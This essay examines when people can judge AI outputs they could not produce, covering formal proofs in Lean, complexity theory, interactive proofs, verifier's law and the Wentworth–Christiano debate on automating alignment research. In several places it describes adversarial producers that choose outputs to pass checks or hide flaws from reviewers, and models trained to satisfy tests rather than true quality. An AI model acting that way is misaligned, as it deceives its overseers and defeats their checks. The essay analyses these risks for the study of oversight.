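# AI outputs that people could not have produced and AI outputs that people cannot judge

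## Producing an output and judging it: two separate limits

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now produce things that people could not have produced. How well people can judge these outputs is a separate matter and varies enormously. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He made the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step of an argument. One day later, users and developers of Lean certified that the proof is correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

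Suppose a government asks the same model for a thirty-year national strategy and gets four hundred pages of competent argument about energy, schools, defence and debt. However many experts read it, none can establish in advance whether the country would do better under this plan than under another. After thirty years, they will know only how the country did under the plan it chose.

The two cases involve different limits. *Generation* means producing an output that has a stated property, such as being a proof of a given theorem. *Evaluation* means deciding, within a tolerated error rate, whether a given output has such a property. Given the time and resources available, an output is *beyond human generation* if people could not have produced it, and *beyond human evaluation* if they cannot decide whether it has the property that matters. The Riemann proof was beyond human generation but well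 within human evaluation. The strategy is beyond human evaluation, and it is hard to say whether people could have written one as good, since nobody can tell how good it is.

### Costs, budgets and errors

A little notation keeps the two limits apart. Let *x* be a task, *y* an output offered as an answer to it, and *P* a property that *y* may or may not have. Then let

- *G* be the least cost to people of producing some *y* that has *P*, working without the AI and by a method they can rely on (anyone may hit on a good answer by luck);
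- *E* be the least cost to people of deciding whether a given *y* has *P*, with a chance of error of at most *e*;
- *B* be the budget, meaning the time, money and skilled labour that people have for the job.

The output is beyond human generation if *G* > *B*, and beyond human evaluation if *E* > *B*. A producer can pick any convenient output that has the property, while a judge has to assess the output they are given, however awkward it is and whoever chose it.

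The claim that people cannot judge an output is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies the property being judged, the resources and aids the judges may use, and how much error is tolerated. Changing any of these can change whether people can judge the same output.

People most often leave out the property being judged. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to write, yet any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Clicking around the site will not show whether the code is free of security holes. Readers of the national strategy can likewise confirm in an afternoon that its sums add up without learning whether it is wise. When an AI company releases several outputs together, people can easily confuse them. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof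 of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a Lean proof along with a written one. The three researchers found that the two proofs do not correspond, so a successful check of the Lean code leaves the written argument unchecked.

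Budgets matter partly because the truth can take a long time to come out. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the cost of verifying a task as an expert's wage, multiplied by the time until the outcome is known and divided by the expert's stock of experience. That time is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. They also name business strategy among the tasks where the truth depends on subtle variables that are costly to measure. They count a task as unverifiable if checking it would cost more than a certain budget, the most that anyone would pay for the check. Taken literally, and with the same expert, their formula makes a strategy whose results arrive after thirty years about 11,000 times as costly to verify as a proof whose verdict arrives in a day. The formula probably understates the cost of verifying the strategy,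 because it assumes that waiting settles the question.

The time available to judge each output can also shrink because there are more outputs. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, writes that AI now generates a full scientific paper in minutes, while each submission takes reviewers hours. If a journal has 1,000 reviewer-hours a month and monthly submissions rise from 100 to 1,000, the time available for each paper falls from ten hours to one. Reviewers then can't evaluate papers that they could have judged a year earlier, even though the papers are no harder to judge.

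Tolerating less error also takes more work, at least when mistakes are random. If judges are right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, one judge is enough when *e* is 30 per cent. A majority vote of eleven reduces the error to about 8 per cent, but takes eleven times the work. Adding judges does not help when they all lean the same wrong way, because the majority repeats the mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such a task, *E* may have no finite value for a small *e*, however many people judge the output.

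*Aided evaluation* is evaluation by people who use tools, experiments or other AI systems, and it is how people know most of what they know about recent AI outputs. At one minute a line, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 140 years to read the Riemann proof, so unaided readers cannot feasibly check it, and only the software makes the check easy. Wei gives simpler examples of aids, such as an answer key for a competition problem or a good set of test cases for a program. Other AI systems can also help. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike considers a large body of code written by a language model. People are poor at finding subtle bugs in it, but once a second model has pointed to a suspected bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is real.

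### Four combinations

*G* and *E* are separate, so either can exceed the budget while the other stays within it. Each example below is classified for a particular property and budget, and some would belong in a different row if these changed.

| | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| People can produce it and can judge it (*G* ≤ *B*, *E* ≤ *B*) | The correct sum of two 900-digit numbers, with a free afternoon | A short script that renames a folder of photographs |
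| People cannot produce it but can judge it (*G* > *B*, *E* ≤ *B*) | A solved sudoku, for someone with two minutes | A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean |
| People can produce one but cannot judge a given one (*G* ≤ *B*, *E* > *B*) | An essay in which every statement is true, with one hour to write or check it | A few thousand lines of code with no flaw hidden on purpose, with a week to write or review them |
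| People can neither produce it nor judge it (*G* > *B*, *E* > *B*) | A choice of ten shares that will beat the market over forty years | A thirty-year national strategy better than any that the country's own planners would have written |

People tend to forget the third row because they generalize from proofs and puzzles, where judging is easier than producing. Wei observes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A writer can keep to what she already knows, while an editor who doesn't know the subject has to look up every claim. His other example is a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to state and years to test on a population. The code example is more extreme. A programmer knows whether she has hidden anything in her own program, but a reviewer has to search every line for something she may have put where reviewers don't look. An *adversarial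 producer*, one that selects outputs for passing the check rather than for having the property, can therefore make an ordinary piece of work impossible for people to judge.

Catalini and colleagues also divide work into four regimes, similar but not identical to those in the table. They compare the cost of verifying a task with the cost of *automating* it, whereas *G* is the cost to people of doing it. A proof that no mathematician could find, but that a machine can find and check cheaply, would therefore belong in what they call the Safe Industrial Zone, alongside routine work. The regime that worries them is the Runaway Risk Zone, where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable. It includes outputs from both the third and fourth rows of the table, because whether people could have done the work themselves doesn't affect whether they can afford to check it.

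People dispute how the world's tasks divide among the rows. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. Another comment describes the matter as very testable, but very resource-intensive to test.

### What "cannot" can mean

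The word "cannot" in these definitions covers three quite different situations.

Sometimes checking an output is just *too slow or too costly*. *E* is finite but exceeds the budget, as with the journal that has one hour for each paper. More reviewers or a better tool would solve the problem. Many complaints that AI output is impossible to check are of this kind, and they may be out of date within a year or two of someone building such a tool.

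An output can also be *beyond present skill*, so that more hours from the same people do not help. Eighteenth-century physicians could not have designed a measles vaccine by working harder. Evaluation can face the same limit. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it hard to see how the available techniques would help average workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to evaluate novel research in string theory. Physicists can evaluate it, so a claim that people cannot judge an output needs to specify which people as well as what budget they have. A more troubling case would be an output that the best living experts are as poorly equipped to evaluate as those workers are to evaluate string theory. New training or new concepts might eventually bring it within reach, though nobody can say when.

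The strongest reading is *impossible in principle*. No procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop running, although the answer is obvious for many individual programs. The national strategy is hard to judge for a different reason. Its merit depends on a comparison with what would have happened under another strategy, which nobody can observe. Governments can sometimes get round this for smaller policies by trying them in some towns and not in others, but they have no second copy of the country on which to try the alternative for thirty years. Experts may still form reasonable opinions about the plan, but they cannot demonstrate that their error is small.

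If no output with a given property exists, as with a proof of a false statement in a sound proof system, an AI cannot produce one either. So when an AI produces an output that people could not have produced, they lacked the resources or skill. Judging an output, however, can be impossible even in principle, because the output can have a property that nobody will ever be able to confirm.

### Checking and understanding

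A person can have excellent grounds for believing a theorem without knowing why it is true. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid deductions that can be checked mechanically, without understanding the argument. An intelligible proof is a set of ideas that mathematicians can understand, explain to one another and use to make further progress. They argue that the two used to come together, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. With AI, the existence of such a proof no longer guarantees that anyone has grasped those ideas.

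On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three AI-assisted proofs from most to least "digested". The first, about fluids without friction, came with a proof that people can read. The second, about fluids with friction, had a paper whose general strategy was clear but which still needed proper writing up. The Riemann proof was last because it existed only in Lean. All three have Lean versions, so software can check them all, but today a mathematician can learn much more from some than from others.

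Critics of the Riemann proof have sometimes conflated understanding a proof with confirming that it is correct. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the document, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. The complaint about understanding was fair. A week later, Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) described mathematicians still scrambling to make sense of the code, and put the unreleased version in ordinary language at 60,000 pages. The complaint about certainty is much weaker. It requires *e* to be zero, a standard no refereed paper meets, and the association wrote before several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

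Understanding without correctness also causes trouble. De Toffoli and Duede recall that the mathematicians Jaffe and Quinn complained about William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces, arguing that a major insight with incomplete proofs could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" for others in the field.

In the notation above, "is valid" and "gives people ideas they can use" are two properties, each with its own *E*. It took a day to establish that the Riemann proof is valid, but it may take years to establish whether it gives people ideas they can use. Which property matters depends on what people want the output for. Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and that the proxy loses its value once machines can generate proofs without that understanding.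 An engineer who only needs to know that a formula holds may not mind. But no software can certify the national strategy, so a judge has to rely mostly on following the argument for it. If people cannot understand that argument, they usually cannot evaluate it.

### Transformative AI

Much of the interest in these limits comes from people thinking about *transformative AI*. Holden Karnofsky (2016) set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He roughly defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed definition includes any of the following: AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing the technology behind such a transition; AI that could do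 the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, or that account for over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people; or a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition.

Karnofsky's definition explicitly allows for AI systems that lack many human abilities and have their effect through a few domains. The bar is still very high, and Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* distinguishes it from looser talk of transformative technologies. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal have since proposed a measurable threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they look for growth in total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, of at least three to five times the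 historical rate. Both definitions concern the size of the effect and leave open whether people could check the outputs that cause it.

Some writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that an AI useful enough to change the world must also be dangerous, because people would have to act on outputs they could not check. The argument works only if people could not judge the useful outputs, and this does not follow from their being unable to produce them.

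## When checking is easier than finding, and when it is harder

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take a long time to find out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, but anyone who is given such a colouring can check it border by border. The colouring is a *certificate*, meaning extra information that comes with an answer and makes it quick to check. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose "yes" answers all have short, quickly checked certificates.

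### Certificates and blind search

*A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* gives the standard definition of NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if there is a fast test *R* such that the answer for an input *x* is "yes" exactly when some short string *w*, called a certificate, makes *R*(*x*, *w*) equal 1. "Fast" and "short" mean that the test's running time and the certificate's length are polynomial in the length of *x*, so they grow no faster than some fixed power of it, such as its square or cube. The class P, which lies inside NP, contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate.

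A formal proof is also a certificate. Suppose a theorem has a proof *n* bits long. Software can check the proof in one pass, in time roughly proportional to *n*, but a blind search may have to try all 2ⁿ strings of that length. For *n* = 100, a computer that tries a billion strings a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

| Length of the proof | Strings to try | Time for a blind search |
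|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The 100-bit proof takes only two and a half times as long to check as the 40-bit one, and it is still at most a dozen characters long.

Mathematicians don't look for proofs this way. They reuse old arguments and drop hopeless approaches early, so 2ⁿ describes a search with no method at all. The P versus NP question is whether a good method always exists. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) defines it as whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem that it can verify in polynomial time. The conjecture P ≠ NP is that it cannot.

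People can also check an answer without being able to justify the method that produced it. Cook notes that students in a first course on differential equations learn techniques they don't yet know enough mathematics to justify. They can still check a solution by substituting it into the equation.

### What P ≠ NP would and would not imply

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. In the comments on his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth put the probability that P = NP at 10 to 15 per cent, and guessed that most of his readers would put it lower.

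If P ≠ NP, no method can settle the three-colour question in polynomial time for every map. The same is true of thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and circuit design. These problems are "NP-complete", meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

The conjecture that P ≠ NP implies little about any particular task. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and the maps or timetables that people work with in practice may be easy. It also concerns how fast running time grows with the size of the input, *n*, rather than how long an input of a given size takes. A method whose running time grows as the hundredth power of *n* counts as polynomial but is useless in practice, while a blind search for a 40-bit proof takes only 18 minutes at a billion candidates per second. Even if the conjecture is true, some problems in NP are easy, because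 NP includes every problem in P. Factoring large numbers could turn out to be easy too. The conjecture doesn't cover problems outside NP, or tasks that nobody has managed to state as a mathematical problem.

Checking can be much harder than finding (*E* much greater than *G*) only when many different outputs would be acceptable. If a question has a single right answer and someone has a reliable way to find it, they can check anyone else's answer by working out their own and comparing the two, which takes hardly more effort than finding it.

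### One number, both ways round

Checking the prime factors of a large number is much easier than finding them. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this difficulty for its security. One of the numbers that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge is 896 bits long, or 270 digits. If its two factors are about equally long, trying every possible factor would take up to 2⁴⁴⁸ divisions, or about 7 × 10¹³⁴. The best known methods are much faster but still require a large computation. A laptop can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, which takes less than a millionth of a second, and a quick test to confirm that both are prime.

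Now suppose the task is to produce a number of this size with exactly two prime factors. Anyone with a laptop can pick two random 448-bit primes and multiply them in about a second. Someone who receives only the product can quickly establish that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way, on an ordinary computer, to show that it has exactly two prime factors without finding them.

The primes are the certificate. If the maker passes them on with the number, checking it is trivial again, but if he deletes them, he can check it no more easily than anyone else. How hard an output is to judge therefore depends heavily on what comes with it, and people who commission work from an AI can ask for the certificate as well as the answer.

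### Claims that there is no flaw

A certificate in NP shows that something exists, such as a colouring or a factor. When people check a piece of work, they often want to know that something does *not* exist, such as an input that crashes the program or a clause in the contract that opens a loophole. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but proving it means covering every case. A program that takes a 100-bit input has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so testing them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years, as long as the blind search above.

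Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP. For the hardest of these problems, computer scientists know of no general way to provide short certificates for "yes" answers, and most suspect that none exists. Programmers have long faced this difficulty. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who called testing "hopelessly inadequate" because it is good at showing the presence of bugs but not their absence. Luu disagrees with the many programmers who concluded from this that informal reasoning about code matters more than testing it. A person reasoning informally can also miss a case.

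Checking that something works on every input is hard, but finding something that does can be harder. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* compares the two tasks for reductions, programs that translate questions of one kind into equivalent questions of another. When simple logic circuits specify both kinds of question, deciding whether a given reduction is correct on all inputs of a certain length is as hard as any problem in coNP. Deciding whether any correct reduction of limited size exists is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of difficulty, because it requires finding a candidate and confirming that it works on every input. Checking a product of two primes was harder than producing one because the maker could choose any number, which someone who has to meet a fixed specification cannot do.

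### Questioning an untrusted prover

A checker who lacks a short certificate can sometimes do just as well by asking questions. In an *interactive proof*, a weak checker exchanges messages with a much more powerful prover she doesn't trust.

Suppose a prover claims that two large networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. Checking every relabelling would take too long, so the checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels at random and asks the prover which network it came from. If the networks are different, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same network under different labels, the shuffled copy gives no clue to the coin toss, so the prover can only guess. A lying prover has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, less than one in a million, of guessing correctly twenty times in a row, so after twenty correct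 answers the checker can be confident that no relabelling exists without having searched for one.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE, which establishes exactly which problems this method can check. IP is the class of problems for which this method can convince a polynomial-time checker of true answers, with only a small chance that the checker accepts a false one, whatever the prover does. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and coNP, as well as problems such as deciding who wins from a given position in various board games, where a good move has to work against every reply.

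The main technique behind it lets a checker confirm the sum of a formula over a huge number of cases. Suppose the formula is a polynomial in *n* variables and the prover claims its values add up to *S* over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The arithmetic is done modulo a large prime *p*, which means that results wrap around to 0 at *p*.

1. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, which he claims is the sum over all settings of the other variables.
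2. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to *S*. She then picks a random number, fixes the first variable at that number, and asks the prover to justify the value that his polynomial takes there.
3. They repeat this for each remaining variable. At the end every variable has a fixed value, and the checker works out the original formula once by herself.

If *S* is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the first test. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the prover's polynomial almost certainly gives the wrong value at the checker's random number, and the prover then has another false claim to defend in the next round. The probability that the checker ends up accepting a wrong sum is at most *nd*/*p*. With 100 variables, a degree of 10 and a prime near 2⁶¹, the checker can confirm a sum of 2¹⁰⁰ terms in 100 rounds, with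 a chance of error below one in a thousand trillion.

Engineers already use descendants of these methods. A speaker in Protocolized's *Bridge Atlas Episode 5* says that compact proofs called SNARKs let even small devices verify computations on the Ethereum blockchain. The designers of SNARKs combine rounds of challenges with "hinting", where the prover supplies extra information that makes verification easier.

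The theorem depends on several assumptions. Someone must have stated the question in exact mathematical form. The prover must be able to answer the challenges, and the theorem allows him unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. The checker's random choices must be unpredictable, since a prover who knew them could make false claims about the two networks without being caught. The checker must also carry out her side correctly. Firsov and Livshits, in *The Ouroboros of ZK*, argue for formally verifying the verifying software, partly because this would make it safe to accept proofs from untrusted parties.

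When these conditions hold, an untrusted AI can lower *E* for claims that people could never check alone. Proposals to have AI systems debate before a human judge are based on the same idea, but the judge has no polynomial to evaluate at the end.

### The halting program and the pile of sand

The idea that checking is easier than finding has also shaped plans for AI safety. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) proposed building an automated researcher for alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He argued that if AI generates most of the research, people can concentrate on evaluating it, which he claimed is a lot easier. A day later, Wentworth (2022) disputed the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He wrote that people who have spent time on P versus NP often believe the principle, but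 that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so they have learned only that verification is easier than generation for those problems.

His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, but as noted earlier, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will halt. The record of a halting program's run is a certificate of sorts, but there is no computable limit on its length.

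Commenters found a weakness in the halting-program example. A programmer can easily write a program that halts by leaving out loops, and anyone can see that such a program halts. She has no reason to write one that is hard to check. One commenter proposed the product of two primes instead, which is a better example because the easy way to make such a number, multiplying two primes, gives a result that is hard to check even for someone who knows the method.

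The most substantial reply, apparently by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, traced the intuition to everyday work instead of complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile clearly qualifies, while judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". The customer can avoid both by asking for a taller pile. Similarly, if a contractor delivers a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one, she can tell him to try again.

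Wentworth answered that verification becomes hard mainly when the method has to work for every possible input, rather than when cases are borderline. It is especially hard when an adversary looks for inputs that will fool the method. Such an adversary would also look for work that fools the customer, so that she never thinks of sending it back. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

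Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not certainty. He agreed that checking arbitrary software for security is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a single flaw anywhere in the code and the defender has to search all of it. But, like Leike with his second model, he expected other AI systems to point out flaws, which people could then usually confirm easily.

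Sending unclear work back is a good policy when the customer can tell that the work is unclear. She will lose some good solutions that nobody can explain simply, but she may be happy to accept that. The policy doesn't protect her from work that only looks clear. Monperrus reports that AI coding assistants produce plausible code that is harder to review than obviously wrong code, and that more bugs pass review because the code looks correct at a glance.

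Another commenter asked how pointing out flaws could ever be enough, since an AI could keep reporting problems and people could keep fixing them without ever learning that none remain. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a project that collects test problems for automated theorem provers, calls a verifier *sound* if every fault it reports is real and *complete* if it reports every fault. Christiano's observation helps people build a sound verifier, but anyone who needs a guarantee that no faults remain wants a complete one, which TPTP considers more important.

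Repeated searches still reduce the number of flaws. Suppose a program has ten, and each round of searching has a 50% chance of finding each one that remains. After ten rounds, the expected number left is about 0.01. But if one flaw is of a kind the searcher can't recognise, it will still be there after a thousand rounds, and the falling number of reports will make the program look safer than it is.

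Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases if they existed, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at obfuscated programming contests and at juries. Juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests to him that jurors can fail to confirm a real error even when a lawyer points it out. A commenter objected that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions or deciding to ignore the official criteria.

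Christiano thought that people could investigate this directly by looking for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred. In software, they can settle a dispute over a vulnerability by attacking the system. He looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

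His approach answers Wentworth's objection for flaws that people can plant, because whoever planted the flaw knows it is there and can count how often reviewers confirm it. It reveals much less about flaws that only a more capable AI could devise. Wentworth has shown that checking is not always easier than finding, and that the general claim fails most badly for statements about every input and against adversaries. Christiano argues persuasively that a customer who can refuse work, demand evidence and tolerate some errors can still delegate a great deal. The remaining disagreement is about customers who cannot tolerate even one serious error, and complexity theory does not settle how often people are in that position.

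### Refrigerators, chairs and contracted code

Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth applied the argument to the objects in his own house. He expects that if he researched almost any of them, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, he would find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice these faults when he bought the object, so the maker had little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to run into the same problem.

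One commenter replied that this shows at most that verification is hard, whereas the claim was that it is easier than generation. A refrigerator with hidden faults counts against that claim only if the buyer could build a better refrigerator more easily than she could notice the faults. Another commenter said he could tell that his pepper grinder ground pepper, though he had no idea how to make one. Wentworth answered that a desk, chair and screen can seem comfortable but hold the neck at a slightly wrong angle, causing pain hours later, when the cause is no longer obvious. He wrote that every product has some properties that are easy to verify, but they are rarely all the ones that matter.

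Each side is right about a different kind of property. "Grinds pepper" has a tiny *E*, while "has no fault that I would have paid to remove" has a large one. Buyers benefit from knowing that a product has the first kind of property. As another commenter noted, a purchase can improve someone's life even if unlimited research would have found something better.

Wentworth also claimed that most real-world problems are outside NP, giving the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values. He couldn't write down a formula for that. If an AI handed him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof starts from the right assumptions about them. A commenter objected that he was using "problem" in two senses. Some mathematical problems, such as counting all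 the solutions to a logical formula, are believed to lie outside NP, but anyone can describe a slow method for solving them, while nobody can describe any method for choosing the refrigerator. The objection is sound, and it makes Wentworth's difficulty more serious, because an interactive proof can help a checker with the counting problem but not with a question she is unable to state.

Contracted software falls between the easy and hard cases. Suppose a contractor returns a large piece of code written in C, and the customer wants to know that it does what she wants and has no security holes. In principle, formal verification could prove both. But Wentworth argued that in practice, stating what she wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would still distrust the verifier's assumptions.

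AI has since weakened the argument about labour. In a June 2026 talk, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described an AI-assisted proof about the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs use memory, and estimated that the proof would have taken five to six months without AI. It also described Signal Shot, a public project to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its implementation. But part of Wentworth's objection still stands, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't help the customer work out whether she has asked for the right thing.

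A commenter who works on software showed that whether checking is easier than doing the work can depend on the level of the project. If a colleague takes over halfway through his work, he would often rather have done the next step himself. He can review a finished feature much faster than he could have built it. Judging whether it was the right feature to build is hard without knowing the whole plan, although a few months of watching users may help. Judging whether the company is heading in the right direction is harder still.

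Waiting for results doesn't always help either. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers, each responsible for one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector still doesn't know whether he did his job properly, because finding out which parts failed would be a large and expensive project of its own.

Some critics accused Wentworth of inferring that most important properties are hard to verify from the fact that some properties are. He replied that he didn't need the stronger claim, because a single property that people can't verify is enough to block them from delegating the work if the AI system can't be safe without it. He added that people can readily delegate whatever is easy to verify, so the hard-to-verify part tends to become the bottleneck.

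### Verifier's law

AI developers have their own reasons for starting with tasks that are easy to verify. In 2025 Wei proposed "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily its answers can be checked. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

The law follows from how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

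- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the score closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the scores rank solutions from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

These conditions are much stricter than *E* ≤ *B*. A government may be able to afford a ten-year trial to find out whether a diet works, but nobody can train a model on millions of ten-year trials. Wei thinks this difference in speed is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

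AlphaEvolve is a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A computer can quickly check any proposed arrangement and rank it by the size of the outer hexagon. In ordinary machine learning, a system that does well only on the problem it practised on has failed, but Wei points out that this doesn't matter here because the aim is to solve one valuable problem once.

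Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and nearly all of those were easy to verify. But he acknowledges that a benchmark without most of the properties that make a task easy to verify would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because existing benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. His claim that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional" to the task's verifiability is also imprecise, since nobody has measured verifiability on a scale. The mechanism is still convincing, and Wei's prediction of a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks, follows from it unless skills learned on those tasks carry over to the rest.

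People design the checks. Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, doubts that any two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. A model trained against one person's tests gets better at what that person thought to measure. For example, a developer training a model to design Wentworth's chair could easily reward it for a chair that is comfortable for five minutes and never discover the problem with the neck.

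The law also affects which achievements people hear about. Suppose an AI produces 500 formal proofs and 500 long-term strategies, all better than any person could have made. People can confirm all the proofs, but they cannot confirm that any of the strategies is better than what human planners would have written. The list of confirmed superhuman outputs would therefore contain only proofs, just as it would if every strategy were worthless.

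People can sometimes use a track record to judge outputs they cannot check directly. A chess grandmaster may be unable to judge a single move by a strong program, but the program's wins show that its moves are good on the whole. This works because chess games are short, numerous and clearly won or lost. A thirty-year national strategy has none of these advantages, and an AI's successes in mathematics are poor evidence of how good its strategies are.

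## Proofs people did not find, checked by machine

Mathematicians have the strictest way of judging outputs they could not have produced, which is to demand a formal proof and check it with a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean. Proof assistants have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022). For most of that time, formal proofs took so much work that they appeared long after ordinary ones. Mathematicians proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, but *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* dates the formal verification to 2005. AI systems now do most of this work, and they sometimes finish the formal proof before anyone has a readable one.

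### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do the checking by hand, but it takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software.

The work starts with a *formal statement* of the theorem. Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain, contains one for the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it says this about the zeta function ζ, which encodes the prime numbers: for every complex number *s* other than 1 and the negative even numbers, if ζ(*s*) = 0, then the real part of *s* is ½. The negative even numbers are "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis leaves out. The statement also excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but every function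 in Lean must return a value for every input.

A proof in Lean is a *proof term*, an expression that encodes the whole argument. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the statement as an item of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order.

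The *kernel*, a small trusted core of the software, alone decides whether to accept a term. For this function, it reasons as follows:

1. The input is a proof of "A and B", so its first item proves A and its second proves B.
2. The output has the second item first, so it is a proof of "B and A".
3. The function therefore turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it.

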